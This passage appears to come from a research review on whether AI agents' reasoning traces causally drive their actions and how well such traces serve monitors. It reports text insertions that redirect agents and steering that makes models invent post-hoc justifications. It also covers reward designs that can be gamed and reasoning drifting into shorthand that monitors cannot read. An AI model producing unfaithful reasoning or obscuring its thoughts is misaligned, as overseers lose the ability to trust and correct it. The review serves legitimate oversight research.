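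The share of examples masked made little difference. In ALFWorld, masking 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples gave scores of 0.61, 0.63, 0.61 and 0.60, all well above the 0.55 without masking. If masking works by weakening a shortcut, one might expect masking more examples to have a clearly different effect. Alternatively, the model may overfit to the actions over five passes through the data, and any reduction in training on them may help. Masking a similar amount of the thoughts instead would help to distinguish these explanations.

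### FRODO

FRODO comes from Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, who treated the reasoning as a *mediator*, a step through which the question affects the answer. Take the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and the altered question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", each with its own reasoning. If acc(x, r) is the model's accuracy on the original question when it reads question x and reasoning r, then

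direct effect = acc(Vulcan, Vulcan reasoning) − acc(Neptune, Vulcan reasoning)

indirect effect = acc(Vulcan, Vulcan reasoning) − acc(Vulcan, Neptune reasoning).

A large indirect effect means that the answer changes with the reasoning even when the question stays the same. The effect varied widely across twelve models and between tasks, and GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning.

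FRODO uses one model to write the reasoning and another to answer. The first learns through DPO to prefer correct reasoning to reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The second learns from three losses. Let x be the question, r the correct reasoning and y the right answer, and let r′ be altered reasoning that leads to the wrong answer y′. The first two losses are

−log p(y | x, r) and −log p(y′ | x, r′).

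The third pushes the right answer's score higher after correct reasoning than after altered reasoning. Together, they train the model to give different answers to the same question when the reasoning differs, so it can't rely on the question alone.

With a model of three billion parameters, FRODO reached 82.1% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning. The indirect effect rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points. Removing the loss term −log p(y′ | x, r′) lowered the indirect effect to 34.6 points.

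Fine-tuning without any reasoning gave an indirect effect of only 19.4 points, so training on reasoning made answers depend on it more. Liu and colleagues, however, found that agents resisted inserted thoughts more as training continued. They attribute the difference to the agents' long prompts, but it may also reflect what each study compared. Paul and colleagues compared models trained with and without reasoning, while Liu and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of training with it. Both findings could hold if a model learns to use reasoning early on and then relies on it less as it masters the task.

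The loss on wrong answers teaches the model to follow reasoning even when it is wrong, so an agent trained with this loss should be more likely to carry out a mistaken plan. Its thoughts would then predict its actions better, but errors in those thoughts would do more harm.

### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied thoughts long enough for researchers to track a decision as it forms. Their agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, moves through a nine-by-nine grid, where it has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but none of its earlier steps. It then writes a thought, with a median length of 1,480 tokens, and moves left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues did not train the model further.

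The title refers to a mismatch between what the agent seems to know about its situation and what it does. To measure it, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate the agent's position and the status of the key and door. This gives a probability q(s) for each state s. They also inferred from the agent's choices how much it values each state, g(s). If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the expected value of an action is

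Q(a) = Σ_s q(s) · g(T(s, a)),

and the *belief-action gap* is the largest Q(a′) over all actions a′, minus Q(a) for the action the agent took. A gap of zero means that, given its estimated beliefs and values, the agent could not have chosen better.

Over 3,194 steps, the gap averaged 0.467 when the agent had to act without a thought and 0.268 when it wrote one. The probes located the agent less precisely after the thought than before it, so a sharper estimate of its position doesn't explain the improvement. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. However, the size of the gap depends on the agent's inferred values, which the researchers fitted separately with and without thoughts. The fitted models predicted only 29% of the agent's actions without thoughts and 45% with them. The fall in the gap is therefore less reliable than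 the findings that follow, which don't depend on estimating the agent's values.

Okcu and colleagues followed 1,276 decisions by cutting each thought off at up to 80 places and forcing an action at each. The probability of the action that the agent eventually took averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the thought and 0.92 over the last quarter. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled. The *commitment point* is the earliest place after which the preferred action never changes, and its median position was 0.49 of the way through the thought.

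In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the agent concluded in favor of its action. The preferred action had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The definitions make this order almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence that the agent decided privately and announced the decision later. The sentence counts only if no later sentence mentions a different action, and an agent that has just stated its conclusion will nearly always act on it if forced to. The timing of the first mention is more informative. Only 37% of decisions settled before the thought first mentioned any move as a candidate. In the rest, the agent had begun to discuss its options in writing before it settled on one.

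The experiments with altered text show that the thought affected the action. In 396 cases, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of a thought from another decision that had led to a different move. On average, the agent assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the added thought's original decision, depending on where the researchers had cut the thought, and 0.13 to 0.16 to the move from the prompt's original decision. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its action in only 5.8% of cases.

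Adding one sentence to the reasoning text was often enough to change the agent's action. One test added a remark that, on a second look, the correct move was the agent's second choice. The agent switched every time if its preferred action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the action in 9.6% of cases. A confident agent was therefore less likely to switch, but its choice still depended on the text.

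### Length, difficulty and the need for a thought

The two studies examined agents in very different positions:

| | Liu and colleagues | Okcu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained on the environment | Not trained on the environment |
| Text before the thought | Instructions, recent steps and the latest observation | The current grid and whether the agent has the key |
| Thought | Much shorter than the text before it | Median of 1,480 tokens |
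| Transplanted thought | Later checkpoints resist it more | The agent mostly follows it |

An ALFWorld agent that has to put a cool tomato in the microwave has little left to work out once its history shows that it has just cooled the tomato. In the grid task, the agent can see everything it needs, but it still has to read the map and find a route. Before it wrote anything, the action it eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess among four moves.

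For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science questions, where the prompts are short, and found that agreement between answers with and without reasoning hardly increased. They take this as support for their explanation based on length. But mathematics problems require more intermediate steps than choosing a command in a simulated kitchen, so difficulty could also explain the contrast.

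Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, help to separate length from difficulty. Their agents, which use Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B without further training, must archive log files without touching any that are locked. Occasionally, a message announces that the lock on a file has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the starting values and later messages. The whole history of observations and commands stays in view, so this information is available whether or not the agent writes a thought.

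Without thoughts, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With thoughts, the figure was 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier text the agent could still read. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 saved histories per model and put different text before the command:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, rule broken | Qwen3.5-9B, rule broken |
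|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the thought had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| A thought about another history | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of all the locks | 32% | 16% |
| The agent's own thought | 6% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of attempted moves and deletions, which numbered between 25 and 128 in each case. With the table of locks, the agent often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Evidently, the agent's own thought had helped it both work out the state of the locks and connect that state to what it was allowed to do.

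The researchers also ran a fairer transplant test on pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. The agent wrote a thought for each version, and the researchers swapped the thoughts. With the thought written for the locked version, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the thought written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the researchers kept the thought and changed the history instead, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

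Editing only the statements about the lock changed the decision in just one pair. The agents seem to have followed the plan in the thought more than the facts behind it. This limits what a successful transplant can show about faithfulness, since an agent may follow the plan whatever reasons come with it.

In a harder version of the task, where the lock also changed once during the episode, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped thoughts, but swapping them made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

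Writing a new thought at each step reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of rule-breaking by 20.9 points, and keeping earlier thoughts in the history reduced it by a further 0.5. In episodes twice as long, keeping them helped more, reducing the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. But old notes also misled the agent when it wrote no new thought. In 75 cases, a file was locked after a note had correctly recorded it as unlocked. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of these cases with its notes in the history and in 10 without them.

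These agents had a full history and still depended on their thoughts, which suggests that the length of the history matters less than the work needed to get from it to the action. This result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because these agents had no training on the file system. With enough training, they might learn to track the locks without writing anything.

### Does early commitment make a thought post-hoc?

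One argument is that if one can predict the action before the agent finishes thinking, or even before it starts, then the remaining text can't have determined the action and must be a justification for it.

The best evidence for this argument comes from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool in response to a request. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with a score above 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for both models on both benchmarks. The researchers then pushed the models' activations toward or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Pushing the activations in an unrelated direction reversed none.

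The reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed toward a tool call, it mentioned the same problem in its reasoning, gave reasons to proceed anyway, and set the volume to 100.

This is good evidence that a model can invent reasons for a choice that something else caused, but weaker evidence that the choice comes before the reasoning in ordinary use. A probe may detect a feature of the request that usually leads to the decision, such as whether a suitable tool is available. The researchers also applied the push throughout the response, so it affected the reasoning as well as the starting point. With Qwen3-4B, the strongest push reversed 26% to 62% of decisions when the model reasoned and 18% to 29% when it didn't. Reasoning probably wouldn't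 make the model easier to push if it were only commentary on a settled decision. Much of the push's effect may have come through the reasoning, although the reasoning also gave the push more tokens to act on.

Commitment points also need careful interpretation, because researchers can identify them only in hindsight. Suppose two players toss a fair coin many times, with one scoring a point for each head and the other for each tail. About half the time, the eventual winner takes the lead for good in the first half of the game, even though every later toss could still have gone either way. A median commitment point of 0.49 is therefore compatible with a decision that remains open until late in the thought. In the grid world, an agent that gave its preferred action a probability above 0.9 still had an 8.9% chance of later preferring a different action. The choice is fairly settled at that point,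 but the second half of the thought can still serve as a check that usually confirms it.

The beginning of a thought may have an effect even when the end has none. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence on mathematics, logic and science questions, keeping only cases in which the reasoning had improved the answer. One sentence usually produced most of the rise in the model's confidence. That sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning with Google's Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% with gpt-oss-20b.

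They then changed a fifth of the numbers on one side of that sentence or the other, using gpt-oss-20b and competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when the changed numbers were in or before that sentence, and in 95% when they were after it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the second case the model could still read the intact first part. It still shows that a thought can determine an answer early on and then continue for many sentences with little effect, so it would be wrong to call the whole thought post-hoc.

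Earlier reasoning may also improve the action an agent takes immediately, without writing a thought first. Suppose an agent at first has to write out that a dirty plate must go to the sink before the table. After training on hundreds of such thoughts, it goes to the sink at once because its weights have absorbed the reasoning. The thought it writes now doesn't change the action, but it may still give the right reason. Robots that learned from thoughts and then acted well without writing any show that such absorption is possible.

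To test whether training on thoughts improves a language-model agent's actions even when it doesn't think, researchers could compare an agent trained on thoughts with one trained only on actions, making both act without thinking. Liu and colleagues' parallel curves don't show this, because both kinds of action would also improve if the model only became more familiar with the commands and the usual order of steps.

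Skipping the thought puts the model in a format it may rarely or never have used in training, which can greatly change its actions. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B as an agent that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. When it should have stayed silent, the agent spoke 98.9% of the time without a thought and 23.2% of the time with one.

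A probe found little sign that the model had decided on an action before its thought began. The probe scored 0.664 before the thought and 0.976 after it, while a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631. The action the model took when forced to skip the thought therefore seems to have been a default it falls back on when it can't think, rather than an earlier decision that thinking would have overturned in most cases. But a version that Mendi and Bent trained to decide without thoughts had settled its decision by the end of the prompt, where the probe scored 0.997.

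The same default distorts truncation tests, making decisions look more dependent on the thought's content than they are. Cutting a thought short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. Keeping the first half of the real thought moved decisions back toward those the model made with the full thought, so its content had a modest but reliable influence.

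Mendi and Bent also tried to strengthen that influence with reinforcement learning. Their reward was

r = 1(decision is right) · (1 + 0.3 · d),

where d is 1 if the full thought leads to a different decision from a truncated one, and 0 otherwise. The agent became neither more accurate nor more dependent on the content of its thoughts than one trained for accuracy alone. Mendi and Bent suggest that the reward has the same flaw as the truncation test, since a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a thought, whatever it says.

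## Audits of agent traces

In an audit, researchers read each thought in recordings of an agent's finished attempts beside the action that followed, and count how often the two disagree. This takes less work than altering thoughts and running the agent again, and it can be done on a training set as well as on a trained agent. The measured consistency depends heavily on how the researchers decide which action a thought recommends.

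### Reading a conclusion out of free text

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line giving the decision (fold, check, call or raise), and finally the move in a computer-readable format. Wang extracted the conclusion of the reasoning in two ways and compared each result with the move. One program took the last phrase such as "should raise" from the free text, and the other read the decision line.

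| Model | Inconsistent, by free text | Responses with a readable phrase | Inconsistent, by decision line | Responses with a decision line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the phrase search had almost nothing to read.

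Wang attributes the higher figures to parsing errors. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" has mentioned two moves, and the program often picks the wrong one. This probably explains most of the gap, but the decision line also makes agreement easy, because it comes just before the move and the model only has to repeat a word. If the reasoning favored a raise and the model then wrote "call" twice, the check would miss the mismatch.

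### From the reasoning to the conclusion

To examine that earlier step, Wang had the models write four labelled lines: their equity (roughly, the chance of winning the hand), the pot odds (the cost of calling, divided by the size of the pot after the call), a rule and a decision. The prompt supplied the rule:

fold if equity < pot odds; raise if equity > pot odds + 0.05; otherwise call.

In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is far above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku copied out the rule correctly but then called. The stated reason was that a marginal hand did not justify raising against several opponents.

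Haiku gave 1,928 complete responses of this kind, and 731 of its moves differed from a reference move that Wang computed from simulated hands. Of the 653 errors Wang could classify, 37.8% involved a badly wrong estimate of equity, 28.8% were close calls, and in the remaining 33.4% Haiku misapplied the rule to reasonable estimates. Misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

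In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the rule required a raise and Haiku chose a milder action. Its equity exceeded the threshold for raising by an average of 0.19, a wide margin. Wang infers that Haiku can make the comparison but that its cautious remarks override it. In a further test, Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference move rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

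The rule itself partly causes the one-sidedness. When it requires a raise, every departure is more cautious, because no move is bolder than a raise. The 99.5% would be easier to interpret alongside a count of how often the rule required a fold or a call.

The failure occurs between a correct calculation and the choice, much like the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in bandit games. But misapplying the rule does not necessarily make the agent's stated reasoning unfaithful. Raising whenever the equity beats the pot odds by more than five points is a crude rule, and a sensible player would not always follow it. Haiku may have called because the hand looked weak, in which case its remark gives the real reason and only the copied rule had no effect on the choice. Misapplications fell when Wang banned such remarks, which fits this explanation, but the same instruction also told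 the agent that it must raise, which could have changed the moves by itself.

### Thoughts, actions and results in software repair

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, read traces by hand. They took 40 trajectories from each of three prompted agents that fix faulty programs: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About ten of each 40 had succeeded. The researchers started without fixed categories and added labels as patterns emerged, until they had labelled some 14,000 pairs of neighboring items:

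| Pair | Labels |
|---|---|
| Thought and its action | Alignment, misalignment |
| Thought and next thought | Follow-up, refinement, redundancy, divergence, contradiction |
| Action and next action | Follow-up, refinement, repetition, divergence |
| Result and next thought | Follow-up, refinement, no influence, misinterpretation |
| Result and next action | Informative, triggering, no influence |

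Misalignment between a thought and its action was rare, and more common in failed runs. The last two columns show how often the result of an action had no influence on the next one:

| Agent | Misaligned, successful runs | Misaligned, failed runs | Result ignored, successful runs | Result ignored, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
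| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% | 21.7% | 27.2% |

A single mismatch between reasoning and action can add many steps to a run. RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for one bug and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix. The run continued to step 38, although a correct patch was available at step 6.

The link between mismatches and failure is weaker than the table suggests. AutoCodeRover takes about six steps per run, so its successful runs contained only about 60 steps in all. At the failed runs' rate, those steps would contain about three mismatches, so finding none could be luck. Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of its ten successful runs, but the failed runs were also nearly twice as long and so had more chances to contain one. Bouzenia and Pradel state that their findings are correlations, and a difficult bug could cause both the mismatches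 and the failure. In RepairAgent, ignoring results separated failed runs from successful ones much more clearly than misalignment did.

The low rates also depend on what counts as alignment. A thought such as "I need to understand this code better" fits almost any search the agent runs or file it opens next, so vague thoughts rarely count as misaligned.

### Phone and web agents

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, found far more disagreement between thoughts and actions in GUI-Owl-7B, a model specialized in operating screens. Three other models each made 32 attempts to infer an action from each thought, and the researchers compared the majority answer with the agent's actual action. The two differed in 2,493 of 10,000 steps. The agent's action was correct in 73.7% of the steps where they matched and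 18.3% of the steps where they differed.

The judges' errors may account for much of the difference from the software agents. Qu and colleagues tested the procedure on 648 steps they had sorted by hand. If their "true positives" are consistent steps, as the wording suggests, the judges recognized 84% of the consistent steps and 95% of the inconsistent ones. If they made errors at the same rates on the 10,000 steps, the real share of inconsistent steps would be closer to 12% than 25%.

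The judges' skill may also make the link with success look stronger than it is. All three can operate a phone, so when a thought is vague, they may supply the action they would have chosen themselves, which is often the right one. An agent that acts differently is then likely to be wrong, whatever its thought recommended.

Some mismatches between thoughts and actions have little to do with reasoning. Qu and colleagues examined 108 inconsistent steps. In 66, the agent took the wrong kind of action, such as scrolling after a thought about tapping. In 40, it chose the right kind of action but aimed it at the wrong place. A thought about pressing the search button can accurately describe the agent's decision even if the tap lands beside the button.

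Ishmam and Marino found mismatches between reasoning and action in their web agents and call them the most striking failure they saw. In one example, the task is to count the articles on Morocco that a news site published in 2009. The agent's thinking and memory note both record exactly one, but it then sends the user the answer "Two". Such errors were more common in the final action of a run. Training on GPT-5's trajectories reduced them but did not eliminate them. Ishmam and Marino give examples but no rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

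Their comparison is the closest available to an audit before and after self-training. No published audit seems to have followed an agent through training on its own trajectories and counted the mismatches between thought and action in each round. Outcome filtering should remove some mismatches, including those in the Morocco run, which gave a wrong answer. Few would probably remain, since Bouzenia and Pradel found that at most 1% of the steps in successful runs were misaligned. In data like theirs, a further check for agreement between thought and action would remove little.

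### Agents that audit their own reasoning

Bouzenia and Pradel recommend that agents check their actions against their thoughts. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a related check, SAVER, into the agent, but SAVER checks whether each reasoning step has support. In the paper's opening example, an agent correctly names the book series "Animorphs", but only after assuming that a phrase in the question refers to a book from that series.

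SAVER works as follows:

1. The model answers the question in four styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence.
2. The program selects two answers whose reasoning differs in structure.
3. The model looks for six kinds of fault in each, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions. For each fault, it records the step and a test that a repair must pass.
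4. It rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, up to ten times, until it finds no more faults.
5. The agent commits to the better of the two answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on question answering, using models with three to eight billion parameters and no further training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA:

| Method | Exact answers | Faults per trace | Traces without faults |
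|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 38.3% | 1.98 | 24.9% |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8% | 1.37 | 42.7% |
| SAVER without the repair | 44.0% | 1.56 | 33.7% |
| Full SAVER | 43.7% | 0.37 | 81.4% |

The audit and repair made the reasoning look much better but did not change accuracy. The gain over plain chain of thought must come from other parts of the method, such as choosing among several answers.

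The fall in faults is also hard to interpret because the same audit procedure guided the repairs and scored the result. A model that misses a certain kind of error will neither repair nor count it. Yuan and colleagues call a step unfaithful when the available evidence does not support it, but repairing such steps can make a trace less faithful in the usual sense. If the agent reached "Animorphs" by association, the original trace showed this, while a repaired trace might cite a proper source that played no part in the answer. Training on such repaired traces would add a kind of hindsight thought to the training data.

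### Filtering training data by agreement

Developers of agents that operate screens already select training data for agreement between thought and action. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes the clearest test of whether this helps. Its developers started with recorded actions from public datasets and had a stronger model write the thoughts. That model saw the recorded action but could choose another if it had good reason. They then applied two filters:

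- Qwen3-VL-8B predicted the action ten times for each step, and the developers dropped steps where fewer than 30% of the predictions matched the recording.
- Qwen3-VL-32B drew a box around the screen element that the generated text named as the target, and the developers kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box.

Filtering left about half of the data. It raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of single steps in Android apps by 4.5 points, and by 6.3 points when the model had four attempts.

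It is doubtful that agreement between text and action produced this gain. The test has 398 steps, so 4.5 points is about 18 steps. Only one of the two filters, the box check, compares the agent's text with its action, and the developers tested both filters together. They estimate that roughly 20% of the labels in AndroidControl, one of their source datasets, are wrong. Removing wrong labels should help an agent even if it never writes a thought.

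The prediction filter may also strengthen the shortcut from history to action. It favors steps where a model can guess the action from the instruction, the earlier actions and the screen, and a thought adds the least at those steps.

*ANCHOR* (2026) applies a stricter check to steps that several tasks share. A model writes ten candidate thoughts, each with an action, and the pipeline keeps one whose action matches the recording and fits the change on the screen. This resembles the second stage of *UI-TARS*, except that the model also sees the screen after the action when it checks the fit.

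Agreement can also serve as a reward. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses rules to compare the intention in a thought with the action, and gives a score s between −1 for a contradiction and 1 for a match. The reward is

R = (s + 1) / 2.

An agent gets a reward near 0 if it writes "type" and then clicks, and about 0.5 if its thought is too vague to check. The easiest way to get the full reward is to end every thought by naming the next action. That would help a reader predict what the agent will do, but it would not make the agent's stated reasons more accurate.

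### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

Suppose two agents are each holding the mug, and both write "only the desk is left" before putting it on the desk. One of them worked out the next step while writing. The other had settled on the desk as soon as it read its history, and the same decision then shaped both the sentence and the command. In symbols, the two agents work like this:

history → thought → action

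history → decision → thought and action

Both arrangements can produce perfect agreement, so counting matches cannot distinguish them. The second is a realistic possibility. Agents can settle on an action early, and Liu and colleagues found that prompt actions and CoT actions increasingly agree during training. An audit of such an agent could find high consistency at the stage when its thoughts matter less.

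Models also readily produce reasons that suit their behavior. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained mainly on the choices of a depressed person, such as staying in bed. The models began to write gloomy interpretations of events that justified those choices, although the training had not directly taught these interpretations.

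In some pipelines, the reasoning agrees with the action because of how developers write the data. *InfiGUIAgent* (2025) generates plans with the recorded action in view so that the plans lead to it. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) has a second model revise both the thought and the recorded action after the agent has acted. This gives the agent a more accurate history for its next step, but an audit of the revised record would measure the second model's revisions.

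If an agent concludes that the answer is one and sends "Two", that conclusion did not determine what it sent. When the thought and the action agree, it takes an experiment to find out whether the thought affected the action. *GUI-Libra* tested this with a three-billion-parameter agent that had learned from another model's thoughts and then from reinforcement learning. The agent completed 25.2% of AndroidWorld tasks when it wrote thoughts and 18.3% when it had to act without them. It was already familiar with acting directly, because half of its supervised training examples contained no thought. Another agent, trained and tested without thoughts, completed 12.2%. These gaps amount to only seven or eight tasks each, but they suggest that the first agent used its thoughts while acting and that learning from thoughts had also improved the actions it took without them.

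## Legibility of learned agent reasoning

An auditor can compare a thought with an action only if the thought is in language the auditor understands. Most training methods don't guarantee this. Fine-tuning, outcome rewards and rewards for the reasoning itself all affect the wording, and a change that makes a thought more pleasant to read doesn't always make it more informative.

### How training affects the wording

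Supervised fine-tuning passes on the style of the kept thoughts along with their content. In one of Ishmam and Marino's examples, a model switched from long, wandering thoughts to one sentence and a plan after training on GPT-5's trajectories. A model that trains on its own successes mostly keeps the style it already had. Odd phrasing can still build up over several rounds, because outcome filtering ignores wording, so a strange phrase in a successful run goes into the next round's data. Restarting each round from the original model, as STaR does, should limit this build-up.

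Outcome rewards constrain the wording less. Suppose the agent in the kitchen with the dirty plates writes either "the mug may be in the dishwasher" or "mug dw prob", and opens the dishwasher equally often after each. Both notes then earn the same task reward on average, so small pressures can decide between them. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, a note that is 12 tokens shorter gains 0.006, which is tiny next to a reward of 1 but always favors the shorthand. A penalty for diverging from the original model favors the full sentence, since the original model would rarely write in shorthand.

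Developers can also reward the thoughts themselves. If a grader gives points for clear, careful reasoning, training favors whatever text scores well, even if it has nothing to do with the action. Training sometimes shapes the thoughts by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists both training against a monitor and thoughts leaking into the text a grader scores among the possible causes of less informative reasoning. Even a grader that sees only the final output can affect the thoughts, because the same model writes both, and what it learns for one may carry over to the other.

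### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known case of reasoning that became less legible under reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. It performed well, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes its text as hard to read and prone to switching languages.

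For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned on a large collection of reasoning, including traces from R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected. The developers then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. The corrected traces are self-generated in the sense that an earlier model in the same line wrote them. But people made the corrections after the text was finished, so the clearer a corrected passage is, the less certain a reader can be that R1-Zero used it to reach its answer.

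*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) measures the effect of the language reward on a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, that had been trained on the same initial data. The reward kept language consistency stable during training, whereas consistency declined without it. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same with the reward, and coding performance was slightly worse. But keeping to one language is only a small part of legibility, since a model could earn the full reward with fluent English that explains nothing.

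*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) tracked reasoning in several languages under GRPO and found that it drifted back to the language that dominated the model's pretraining, while performance in less common languages fell sharply. A developer who tests only in English could easily miss this, since English is usually the dominant language. For a user who writes in another language, the reasoning would score 0 on Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale.

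These models were answering questions, not acting in an environment. An agent reads new observations between its thoughts, which might keep its vocabulary closer to the task's, but the DeepSeek experiments can't show whether this happens.

### Words that lose their usual meaning

Reasoning written in English can still become hard to understand. Bronson Schoen, of the safety organization Apollo Research, reads reasoning from frontier models that most users never see. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) recounts a podcast interview in which Schoen said that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" become much more frequent during training than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their normal meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. One model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics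 problem and then continued working on it.

At least one of the words, "craft", seems to have acquired a new use. Schoen interprets it as the models' verb for turning their analysis into a reply to the user, as in "let's craft message to final". According to Schoen, the models develop such shorthand because nothing requires them to reason in standard English. This explanation fits the example of the two notes about the dishwasher.

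The proportions are one expert's impression, not a controlled count, and they don't show whether the strange words affect the model's actions. Some may be shorthand that the model relies on, while others may be harmless clutter, like much of the wording that *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* found to be redundant. Researchers could replace each odd word with a neutral one and check whether the next action changes.

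Drift of this kind would be easier to notice than the templated thoughts in GTR, which were ordinary English but ignored the situation.

### Readability ratings and training value

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the reasoning that people find easiest to follow is also the best training material. They used questions about which facts in a passage hold at the same time, with 3,798 examples for training and 950 for testing. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on four kinds of text:

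- Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that had led to a correct answer.
- Summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, which GPT-4o-mini wrote.
- Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, with the problem, R1's reasoning and R1's answer in view.
- Correct reasoning that a program built by extracting the relevant facts from the passage.

Training on R1's own reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, all except Qwen3-8B. The program's reasoning was correct by construction but was among the worst training material.

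The researchers then recruited 100 people online and assigned 25 to each kind of text. Everyone read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Statement or measure | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
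| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper labels these figures medians, but the median of 125 whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so they are probably averages. The difference between R1's reasoning and the program's was statistically significant on every measure the researchers tested.

Length could explain much of this result, because R1 often writes at great length, which tires readers but gives the student more text to learn from. The experiment by Bhambri and colleagues shows that readers' preferences are a poor guide to training value. They did not compare readable and unreadable reasoning of the same length, so the experiment doesn't show that hard-to-read text teaches better. Readers also rated R1's reasoning above the middle of the scale, so it was far from unreadable.

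The result may not apply to agents that train on their own short thoughts, because the students learned from a teacher's reasoning and answered questions. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using reasoning only to improve performance and generating separate explanations for users. That would suit a user who wants to understand an answer, but it would be worse for a supervisor, because a separate explanation is another hindsight thought and gives no direct access to the text that may have affected the action.

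### What a monitor can predict from a thought

Supervisors need an agent's reasoning to be more than readable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, broadly defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

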